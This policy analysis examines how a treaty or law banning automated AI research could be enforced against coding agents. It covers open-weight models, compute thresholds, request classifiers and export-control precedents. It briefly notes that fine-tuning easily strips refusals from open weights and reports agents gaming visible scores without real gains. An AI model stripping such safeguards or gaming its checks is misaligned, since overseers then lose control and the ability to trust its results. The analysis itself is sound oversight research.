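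Most customers' projects would remain legal. The bank could fix its export button, and Shopify could probably run an agent overnight on a small model for its own data. A chip company that used an agent to design a more efficient AI chip would be doing restricted research, and the contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun might be too. If their eight chips are H100s running at the speed MIRI assumes, a record attempt uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that Article IV leaves unrestricted. But together the contestants have made training a small language model more than twenty times faster, which is the kind of improvement Article VIII is meant to stop.

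Sellers of coding agents might have to police the ban on research. The treaty would bar member countries from assisting banned research by hosting it or providing "controlled tools", and a government could easily pass that duty on to companies such as Anthropic. Anthropic would then need a classifier to recognise forbidden research among its customers' requests, as it does now for Fable 5, but the rule would also apply to its own staff.

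Governments might have to restrict existing agents more than the draft does. When MIRI wrote it, MIRI thought that running existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. It warned that once an AI could "substantially automate AI development itself", governments would need to control how people used finished models as well as how they trained new ones. METR found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled and guessed that AI was the main cause, which suggests that this point is close or has already passed. A treaty signed now would probably need to restrict running the best coding agents, which would be much harder to enforce than a cap on training.

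### Coding agents compared with weapons

Political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), identify two properties that help explain why countries manage to limit some technologies and not others. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. If they look alike, countries need closer inspections to catch cheating. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology can expose many unrelated secrets, so countries resist inspections.

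Countries can still reach an agreement when a technology has only one of these problems. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, but nuclear technology has few other uses, so many countries have accepted intrusive inspections. Ships are everywhere, but a battleship looks nothing like a cargo vessel, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. A technology with both problems falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". Of the five cases they place there, including cyber weapons and recent drones, only biological weapons led to an agreement, and it has no verification system.

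Coding agents resemble nuclear technology on the first property but not on the second.

| | Nuclear technology | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Physical form | The same plant can make fuel or bomb material | The same weights can serve a bank and a lab |
| Development | Shared until the final weapons stage | Shared throughout |
| Pattern of use | Early stages look alike | Frontier research needs a lab's code and many chips |
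| Speed of conversion | Fast once a country has enough material | Immediate, with a new instruction |
| Range of uses | Narrow | Very wide |
| Cost of adding a user | High | Low |

On this scoring, coding agents belong in the dead zone, but they don't fit it perfectly. Vaynman and Volpe compare military with civilian uses, whereas a ban on AI research would separate one commercial activity from another. They also leave out technologies that only help to make or improve weapons, which is arguably what a coding agent does. They expect most of these to score badly on both properties, but add that countries had little to gain from limiting them. Their theory is also about rival states. The US government would risk much less by inspecting OpenAI itself than by letting Chinese inspectors do it, so the dead zone is a weaker argument against a domestic law than against a treaty.

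Two uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos, American analysts could distinguish them from space rockets, and agreements followed. If labs did their frontier research in separate, declared data centres, AI research might also become easier to distinguish from commercial use of coding agents.

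Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about limiting AI as a whole. They suggest that countries manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities, and accept that they could respond to a violation only after it had done damage. MIRI can't accept that, because it thinks the first violation might kill everyone. It proposes regulating chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can find and count.

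*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large computing clusters between the easy and hard cases of arms control. They are easier to monitor because they are big, use a lot of power and depend on a few suppliers. But one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, so an inspector who checks a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. Daley fears a spiral in which countries restrict access to protect such secrets, which creates doubt and leads to demands for more access. He also warns that compute won't always be a good measure of capability, because models can gain new abilities by doing more computation after training.

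### Why stop everyone?

MIRI would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025), one of the drafters, compared AI development to driving toward a cliff in fog and argued for braking early because nobody knows where the edge is. Stopping early also makes the treaty easier to enforce, because if the existing models are safe to run, inspectors only need to look for new training.

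The halt has to be worldwide because a country that stopped alone would soon lose its lead. In 2025 MIRI estimated that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up.

Whether the treaty's limits are justified depends largely on how great the danger is. MIRI considers even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Someone who shares that estimate could reasonably give up better coding agents for decades, while someone who puts the risk at one in a million would find that absurd.

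### Cost, free speech and enforcement

MIRI acknowledges that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets. Software customers might benefit at first, since chips that now train models could run agents for them. Later, the restrictions on chip research would slow the fall in costs, and the coalition could also limit how many chips the world produced. Scher contrasted the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, whose market was worth around $10 billion, with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion. The comparison is loose, because the size of a market and the value of a company's shares are different measures, but it gives some idea of the resistance to expect.

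The research restrictions raise a different objection, which is that Article VIII could make it illegal to teach or publish banned research even if nobody trained a model with it. MIRI calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" and says it is not excited about doing it. The main precedent it cites is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional, and Scher described the legal position as ambiguous, as it is for past American controls on encryption code. A ban on AI research would affect many more people than nuclear secrecy did, including students who train small models on rented chips.

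The drafters take enforcement more seriously than any other objection. They think inspectors could find data centres with 10,000 H100s fairly easily, but that clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. To detect forbidden research, governments would interview researchers, track their employment, protect whistleblowers and place auditors in companies that used to do AI research. Scher gave the example of OpenAI promising to work only on products, with auditors inside to check. He called this mix of checks a "kitchen sink approach" and was not sure it would work. Members could respond to a country that ignored the treaty with sanctions, then cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres.

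The treaty's plan for limiting research depends on there being few researchers to monitor. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000, few enough for intelligence agencies to monitor. But coding agents let people outside that group run experiments too. Karpathy's agent completed 700 in two days, and a two-day search would stay below the limit for unrestricted training even on 16 H100s. Scher warned in 2025 that if AI systems came to do most AI research, inspectors would have to find out whether anyone was using a model to develop AI. Anthropic already uses a classifier to try to detect this with Fable 5, but Anthropic can read the requests, and an inspector looking for a secret project could not.

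## Open-weight coding models under a ban

Anthropic can screen requests to Fable 5 because they all pass through its computers. A company that downloads an open-weight model can run the agent on its own machines, so no provider sees the requests, applies a classifier, keeps logs or closes rule-breakers' accounts. The publisher can't withdraw the model either, because other people already have copies. Publishers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute.

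Ordinary customers value the same freedom. A hospital can keep patient data in the building, and a software firm can build on a model that its maker can't later change or retire. Open-weight models also tend to be cheaper. One of AISI's long hacking tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are both Chinese open-weight models.)

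### What Kimi K3.1 Pro can do

The strongest open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot began selling access in October and published the weights on 4 November. It made the model by training its earlier Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic jobs, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot also describes a long internal test that resembles AI research. The agent built a simulated human body and the software to train and evaluate a program that made it walk. It then analysed its experiments and revised the program until the figure, which had been collapsing within seconds, walked for 11.2 seconds. When changing the training reward didn't fix the arm movements,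 the agent instead ran separate tests of how the body moved.

Moonshot chose that example, and Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights came out. The model has since matched Claude Fable 5.1 on an outside index.

K3.1 Pro has its own licence, named on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page. The licence for its predecessor, K3, requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially if their revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months (Willison, 2026). This clause governs who makes money from K3 and does not restrict what they use it for. A licence could also forbid AI research, but Moonshot would be unlikely to detect a breach on someone else's machines.

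### Three months behind, or seven

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares an open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that matched its score on a general index. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, which Amazon had published two days earlier, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI compares models on its own general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that agents can complete. AISI tests hacking, as does *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry.

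| Estimate | Skill | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General | The best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Long tasks | Leading open-weight models | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

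The estimates differ partly because they were made at different times. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Barry's estimate dates from October, before anyone could download K3.1 Pro.

The gap between open-weight and closed models also depends on the skill. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, from two closed models, and warned that open-weight models might not repeat them soon. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights. K3.1 Pro may therefore not narrow the gap in hacking much.

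The estimated lag between open-weight and closed models can double depending on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimates may be too low. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, so the lag behind the labs' unreleased models is probably longer.

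None of these estimates measures AI research directly. For commercial coding, a lag of a few months often makes little difference. Mozilla's figures imply that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means a ratio of

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74.

If the best closed agent had an even chance of finishing a job that takes a person 12 hours, the best open-weight agent would have an even chance of finishing one that takes about seven hours, which is far longer than a person needs to fix a broken export button.

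The lag also limits how long a restriction like Anthropic's can work. Less than five months after Fable 5's release, anyone could download K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on Raschka's index and has no classifier to detect frontier AI development.

### Improving an agent without changing its weights

A published model can become more useful after release, because its users can keep improving the scaffold. In Weco AI's experiment, which rewrote scaffolds but kept the models fixed, the agent being improved used Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly cheap model. Srikanth and colleagues chose it because it did as well as the more expensive models they tried on the same budget per task. For this kind of work, someone with a model a few months behind the frontier might not lose much.

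The rewrites also reduced how often the agent raised its visible score on chip-level code without a matching gain on a hidden test. Srikanth and colleagues found that this rate fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the agent that Weco's engineers had built. Both models in the experiment were closed, but a scaffold is ordinary code, and the same method could be applied to an open-weight model.

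There must be a limit somewhere. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, give a simple argument for one. Suppose an agent's quality starts at *V*₀, and the best that any scaffold could get out of the same model is *V*\*. If the successive improvements are *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on, then

*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + … ≤ *V*\* − *V*₀.

The improvements must eventually shrink toward zero, however many times the agent rewrites its scaffold. But the formula doesn't show how far away that limit is. An agent might write a script to test a kind of change it couldn't test before, and then make a series of improvements that had been out of reach. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore think auditors should track changes to the scaffold as well as the model. They propose an experiment that would add tools to a fixed model one at a time, but they haven't run it.

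Researchers tested whether adding more agents helps by giving 55 real software bugs to 30 agents that all used Claude models. Most of the agents failed on 23 of the bugs, and there was at least one bug on which all 30 failed. Similar models tend to have the same blind spots, so a large team of them may be less capable than its size suggests.

The ceiling applies only while the model stays fixed, but anyone who has downloaded a model can train it further. K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with more training, shows how much that can add. An auditor at Anthropic could in principle track changes to both the scaffold and the weights, but nobody can do this for every copy of K3.1 Pro.

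### Whom a ban would bind

A common objection to banning automated AI research is that the ban would bind only those who obey it, and open-weight models support this objection. OpenAI and Anthropic would comply, because a government can fine them or prosecute their managers. Their customers might lose access to coding agents or get weaker ones, while someone willing to ignore the law could continue automated research with a downloaded agent. A ban in the United States alone would also give Moonshot a chance to catch up.

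The objection is strong for small projects, such as a search like Karpathy's, which inspectors would struggle to detect. It is weaker for frontier research because a downloaded agent provides only the labour, and researchers would still need large amounts of compute to run experiments and train the final model.

In Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has computing capacity equal to about 81,000 H100 chips. It is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

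Suppose two labs had equally good agents doing the same amount of work, one with all of Horinger for its experiments and the other with all of Colossus 2. By the square-root rule in Cotra's simple model, the lab at Horinger would make algorithmic progress at

√0.07 ≈ 0.26

times the rate of the other, or about a quarter as fast. Agents need chips too, so if they did all the labour on the same site, the rate would be closer to 7%. No lab depends on a single site in this way, and Horinger probably serves many customers. Even so, the sums suggest that a free copy of a good agent is worth much less to someone without a large data centre.

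Large data centres are also hard to hide. Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips the site probably held. In one image, blurred fan blades showed that the cooling towers were running. Their 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but an inspector wouldn't need a precise figure to know that the site mattered. The images can't show whether the chips are used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

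### How much compute it takes to follow

A weakness of the argument from compute is that following the frontier seems to take much less compute than leading it. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an earlier open-weight model, and that OpenAI used about eleven times as much, 6.6 × 10²⁵, to train GPT-5, though Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, against GPT-5's 150.

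All of Horinger could repeat K2.5's training run in about a day at the efficiency MIRI assumes in its treaty calculations. A limit that banned only the largest American runs would therefore still let Moonshot publish models like K2.5. To prevent such models, the limit would have to be close to the treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP.

But a follower benefits from what the leaders have already tried. If the leading labs stopped, Moonshot would have to find the next improvements itself, which would probably take many more experiments than matching an existing model. It is uncertain how much the lack of chips would then slow it. This is the main disagreement between people who favour a ban and people who think it futile, since both accept that a ban can't recall weights already published.

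### Rules for publishers

A government could require companies to test models before publishing the weights, remove dangerous skills, or delay publication. Moonshot has already done some of this voluntarily by cutting its hacking data. Removing skill at AI research would damage a coding product more than removing hacking skill would.

A waiting period would be easier to apply. Suppose nobody could publish a model's weights until closed models had matched it for six months. Amazon would have had to hold back Ergo for about a week, and Moonshot would have had to hold back K3.1 Pro for almost four months, though customers could still have rented it from Moonshot during that time. The rule would mainly hurt hospitals and other users who can't send their data to an outside company, and small firms that rely on cheap models.

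American rules of this kind would bind Amazon but not Moonshot, and would not affect models already published. They would also change US policy, since export law generally exempts published software. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes that Washington recently "debated a ban and declined it". He defends open models with examples such as a phone app that diagnoses diseased cassava plants for farmers without a signal. A rule that covered only the most capable models would exempt that app but would probably still cover the best coding agents.

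### Rules for cloud providers

Few people can run K3.1 Pro at home. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, as does its predecessor, K3, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page on Dell's model hub pairs with a server built around Nvidia's B300 chips. Many customers therefore pay a host to run the model for them. In July, seven companies were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price.

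A company that hosts an open-weight model receives its customers' requests, so the law could require it to use a classifier and keep logs, as Anthropic does. This would restore much of the oversight that is lost when a model's weights are published, but not for people who run the model themselves. The hosts' customers would face the same false flags as Fable 5's customers, and some would lose the privacy that made them choose an open-weight model. Small hosts might stop offering these models if screening cost too much.

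Other customers rent chips and install the model themselves. The cloud provider knows who they are and how much compute they use, but not what they ask the agent to do. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is based on the customer's identity and the amount of compute. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres abroad that serve such companies must identify their end users, Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

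Rented chips matter a great deal to Chinese developers. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, estimates that China can remotely use foreign compute equivalent to 1 million H100s in 2026, about twelve times Horinger's capacity. The total could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

An advantage of the US rule is that nobody has to decide which jobs count as AI research. But it treats a Chinese bank running a coding agent the same as Moonshot training its next model, if the bank uses enough compute. It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for some American companies. Local firms in those countries may wait longer or pay more for compute, whatever they want it for.

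### Rules for chip owners

The last option is to require owners of large clusters to register them, report big training runs and admit inspectors. This would cover companies that run a downloaded model on their own hardware, and would apply equally to open-weight and closed models. Tang mentions Senate proposals to have the Commerce Department track AI chips.

The burden on ordinary users depends on how much hardware triggers the duty. The MIRI treaty would set the threshold at 16 H100s. Cottier and Bye rate a B300 at about 2.5 H100s, so a single server with eight B300s, the kind Dell pairs with K3, would count as about 20. A bank that bought one to keep its code private would have to move it to a monitored facility.

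A threshold of 1,000 H100s would exempt the bank, most hospitals and many universities, and Horinger would still be about eighty times the threshold. But at the efficiency MIRI assumes, a cluster just under the threshold could repeat K2.5's training run in about nine weeks without its owner having to tell anyone.

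## Export controls on encryption, intrusion and chip-design software

Long before anyone sold coding agents, governments tried to restrict one use of a piece of software without restricting its commercial uses. They mostly used export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or to share them with foreigners inside the country. Much like coding agents, the software was dual-use. Encryption that protects a bank's payments can also protect a foreign army's orders, and a tool that tests the bank's defences can also be used to break into its systems.

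### Encryption: from munition to retail product

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War the United States classed it as a munition, like tanks and missiles, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. By the early 1990s software companies wanted to sell it to ordinary customers worldwide. Officials allowed exports of weak versions fairly easily but restricted strong ones, and they measured strength by the length of the key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. Netscape offered Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys and gave most foreigners a 40-bit version. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message from the 40-bit version in eight days on idle workstations.

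Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, found a different weakness in the rule, which covered encryption but not one-way hash functions. These functions turn an input into a short output that is very hard to reverse. Bernstein wrote a program, Snuffle, that built an encryption system around a hash function. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the code filled fewer than four printed pages, and he wrote it partly to show that the distinction was absurd. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, his English instructions and his academic paper, but exempted the paper after he sued.

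Snuffle illustrates a risk of exempting ordinary coding agents from a ban. If a few pages of code can turn a permitted tool into a forbidden one, the rule controls little more than those pages. A short program that starts one agent from another could weaken a limit on autonomy in the same way.

In December 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and left products designed for military use with the State Department. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) set the new terms:

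- Companies could export some mass-market software after a single review, which might take only seven days for 40-bit products.
- For two years, they could also export 56-bit products if they promised to develop or market "recoverable" encryption, which officials with legal authority could read without the user's knowledge. They had to renew this permission every six months by showing progress.
- Officials decided most other applications case by case.

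The Bureau said it controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" to scramble information, not for any ideas in the code. It therefore did not restrict printed source code but required a licence to export the same code on a floppy disk. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of source code for PGP, a popular encryption program, and rebuilt the software from them.

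The 56-bit limit also aged quickly. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At that speed a 40-bit key would have taken about

56 hours / 2¹⁶ ≈ 3 seconds,

and a 64-bit key about 600 days. A limit that was supposed to keep foreign messages readable to American intelligence had left ordinary customers exposed to anyone with a modest budget. Some of the damage outlasted the rule. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them.

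American exporters can usually object to a control if foreigners can get a similar product elsewhere. President Clinton ruled out that objection for encryption, reasoning that exports might do harm even when comparable products were available abroad. Congress could take the same view of coding agents and disregard the availability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a bank in Frankfurt could still download it.

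### What the Bernstein case settled

In August 1997, a district judge barred the government from enforcing the rules against Bernstein and others who wanted to use or publish his program, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Two weeks later she suspended her order while the government appealed, so the controls stayed in force.

The appeals court ruled for Bernstein in May 1999 by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that people write source code partly for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it as mathematicians use equations. It therefore considered the licence requirement a prior restraint, meaning that people needed the government's permission before they could speak. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests. They had 90 days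 to decide but could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not appeal to a court.

The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not what it expressed. The majority replied that a little "direct functionality" did not remove the code's protection as speech. Judge Nelson, who dissented, thought encryption code was more like conduct than speech, because most people who want it intend to use it rather than discuss it.

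Despite its fame, the case gives only limited support for a right to publish code. The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow, that it did not treat all software as expression, and that it took no view on compiled programs, which only computers are meant to read. The court withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, but the government changed the rules before it could. A judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges must weigh that protection against national security.

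### The line that lasted

In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) largely ended limits on the strength of exported encryption. Companies could export encryption of any key length to individuals, businesses and other non-government buyers in nearly every country. Most products still needed a technical review first, but companies could export them if the Bureau didn't object within 30 days. Sales to foreign governments required a licence unless the product counted as "retail". Officials decided this by looking at what the product did, how it was sold and in what volume, whether customers could modify it, and whether they needed substantial help from the supplier.

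Anyone could publish source code online if they sent the Bureau the code's web address or a copy and charged no fee or royalty for products built with it. A separate provision required the same notice for code that carried such fees.

The Bureau had earlier exempted particular groups of customers, including banks, hospitals and online shops. In 2000 it merged those exemptions into the general one for non-government buyers. If a ban on automated AI research listed approved industries, a general exemption might eventually replace that list too, since so many industries use coding agents.

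One provision came close to a rule based on use. An internet company could use any encryption product to serve the general public, but needed a licence to use the same product for a service provided specifically to a government, such as running a private network for an agency. Officials could check compliance because a private network has a contract and a named customer, whereas a lab that uses its own agent for research has neither.

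The controls loosened further. In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* removed the 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, along with the distinction between government and other buyers there. Since 2021 people who publish standard encryption code have not had to notify anyone, and companies can classify most mass-market products themselves. Exports to sanctioned countries remain restricted, as do exports of some specialised products.

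The controls probably delayed strong encryption abroad during the 1990s, as intended. The government also kept its early look at many new products after it stopped blocking most sales. But the restrictions that lasted depended mainly on who was buying, and they left nearly all commercial use alone.

### Intrusion software: a definition that covered the defenders

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about forty countries, including the United States but not China, on which exports of weapons and dual-use goods to control. Each member then writes its own law. In December 2013 the members added tools for "intrusion software" to the control list, partly because European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

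To meet the definition, software had to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or alter the normal path of a program to make it run outside instructions. The members controlled the systems for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself.

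Security researchers do much of the same work as the makers of intrusion software. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes code that makes a program run instructions supplied from outside, then sends it to the company that can fix the flaw. In May 2015 the Commerce Department proposed a US version of the intrusion-software controls that would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its staff discuss flaws with people in other countries all the time. The department received nearly 300 comments and never adopted the proposal. Also in 2015, HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because Japan's version of the controls was difficult to comply with.

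In December 2017 the members narrowed the entry. They exempted technical information that people exchange to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. They also limited the control on tools to those for generating, delivering or commanding intrusion software, so tools that only communicated with such software were no longer covered.

The US rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry. It includes an exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets companies send these tools to most customers without a licence. The exception is narrower for governments of countries that concern the US government, and for private customers in some of those countries, including China. It doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the system owner's permission.

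The owner's permission is a good test for hacking because it distinguishes an attacker from a security tester even when both use the same tool. AI research has no equivalent test. When an agent speeds up a frontier lab's training run, the lab owns the run and has asked for the help. The work might harm people in the rest of the world, and nobody can ask all of them to approve each change.

The 2015 proposal also shows how a badly drafted ban could harm safety research. Researchers who study dangerous behaviour in models often train models to show it, and they increasingly use agents to run the experiments. A ban defined by techniques, such as automated changes to training code, would stop this work too. Lawmakers could exempt safety work, as the Wassenaar members exempted the disclosure of flaws. That exemption would probably be harder to draft, because a better training method might serve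 both safety and capabilities, whereas a report to the maker of faulty software is fairly easy to recognise.

### Chip-design software: one type of transistor

Engineers design chips with software from a few companies, chiefly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. In August 2022 the Commerce Department announced a control on software "specially designed" for developing chips with gate-all-around transistors, a structure that manufacturers were adopting for their most advanced chips. The control did not cover software for older kinds of transistor. The Wassenaar members had agreed on it the previous December.

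The control on chip-design software depends on what customers are designing, which is easier to establish than why they are designing it, because a transistor's design shows whether the gate surrounds the channel. But a design package can often handle several kinds of transistor, so it was unclear which parts were specially designed for transistors of this type. The department asked the industry which features mattered and gave companies 60 days before the control began. The control covers only certain functions, such as turning a description of a circuit into a physical layout.

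In December 2024 officials extended the controls to more software for designing advanced computing chips, according to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the successor to the Bureau of Export Administration. In May 2025 the Commerce Department told the main suppliers by letter that they needed a licence to sell chip-design software to China. The letters covered ordinary design software as well, so a Chinese company that designed simple chips for washing machines could lose its tools along with one that designed AI chips. The department withdrew the restrictions in early July as part of a trade deal in which China agreed to ease its exports of rare earths. The six-week episode provides little evidence about whether the narrower control worked, because Washington imposed and lifted the broad one during a trade dispute.

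Rules about buyers also depend on knowing who the buyer is. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university that had been on a US blacklist since 2015. Employees had supplied the university under another name. If a law barred frontier labs from buying coding agents, a lab could try to buy them through a small, little-known company.

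### Model weights: the rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of closed AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that sending such weights to any country would have required a licence, and that officials would have reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. However, companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could have used an exception to send weights to most places, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

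In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, the Bureau of Industry and Security worried mainly about theft of model weights, which a thief can copy and send anywhere at once. It placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or API, so a bank abroad could have rented a coding agent as before, even if its developer needed permission to store the weights in the bank's country. This protected commercial use well, but it would also have let a foreign AI lab rent the same agent for research. The Bureau tried to limit the lab's computing power separately. It also told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if they were helping to train a controlled model for a company based in certain places.

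The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, even if they exceeded the compute threshold, so it would not have controlled anything weaker than what anyone could download. This second exemption would also have made the controls temporary. Open-weight models are now about three months behind closed ones, so controls on a new closed model might not last much longer than that.

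The fixed threshold may also have been too high to cover the weights of GPT-5, one of the best commercial models of 2025, which OpenAI released seven months later. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, training GPT-5 took only about two-thirds of the threshold amount of compute. The limit in MIRI's draft treaty is a hundred times lower than the rule's threshold.

No one found out how well the rule worked, because the Trump administration announced two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025 that it would not enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security objected that the rule would stifle innovation, burden companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The last objection was about limits on chips. The Bureau did not specifically object there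 to controlling weights, so the withdrawal is poor evidence that such a control can't work.

The rule remained law for another 18 months. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office, found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect, although the department had told its staff to ignore it. The department formally rescinded the rule in November, and Morrison Foerster notes that this removed the category for model weights.

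Its replacement, the November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese and certain other foreign companies, combines tests of the buyer, the amount of computing power and its purpose. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a provider can't avoid the limit by splitting a large customer's work among several sites.

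The exemption by purpose is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what to show shoppers and social media users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says these do not pose the same threat. A similar exemption for commercial coding would be harder to police because shops and AI labs can use the same coding agent, whereas recommender systems are usually different programs from large language models.

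### Which devices could apply to coding agents

Officials used five main devices to separate restricted software from ordinary commerce.

| Device | Earlier example | Possible effect on coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical parameter | Key length, transistor type, training compute | A limit on the agent's ability would affect every customer; a limit on the size of the training run it works on would affect few |
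| Buyer | Foreign governments, Chinese companies | Sellers could turn away frontier labs, but a lab doesn't need to buy its own agent |
| Stated purpose | Hacking without permission, recommender systems | Customers could promise not to use agents for frontier AI research |
| Mass-market exemption | Retail encryption | Claude Code and Codex would be free for everyone, including labs |
| Publication exemption | Source code, open weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro would be free, and companies could escape the rule by publishing |

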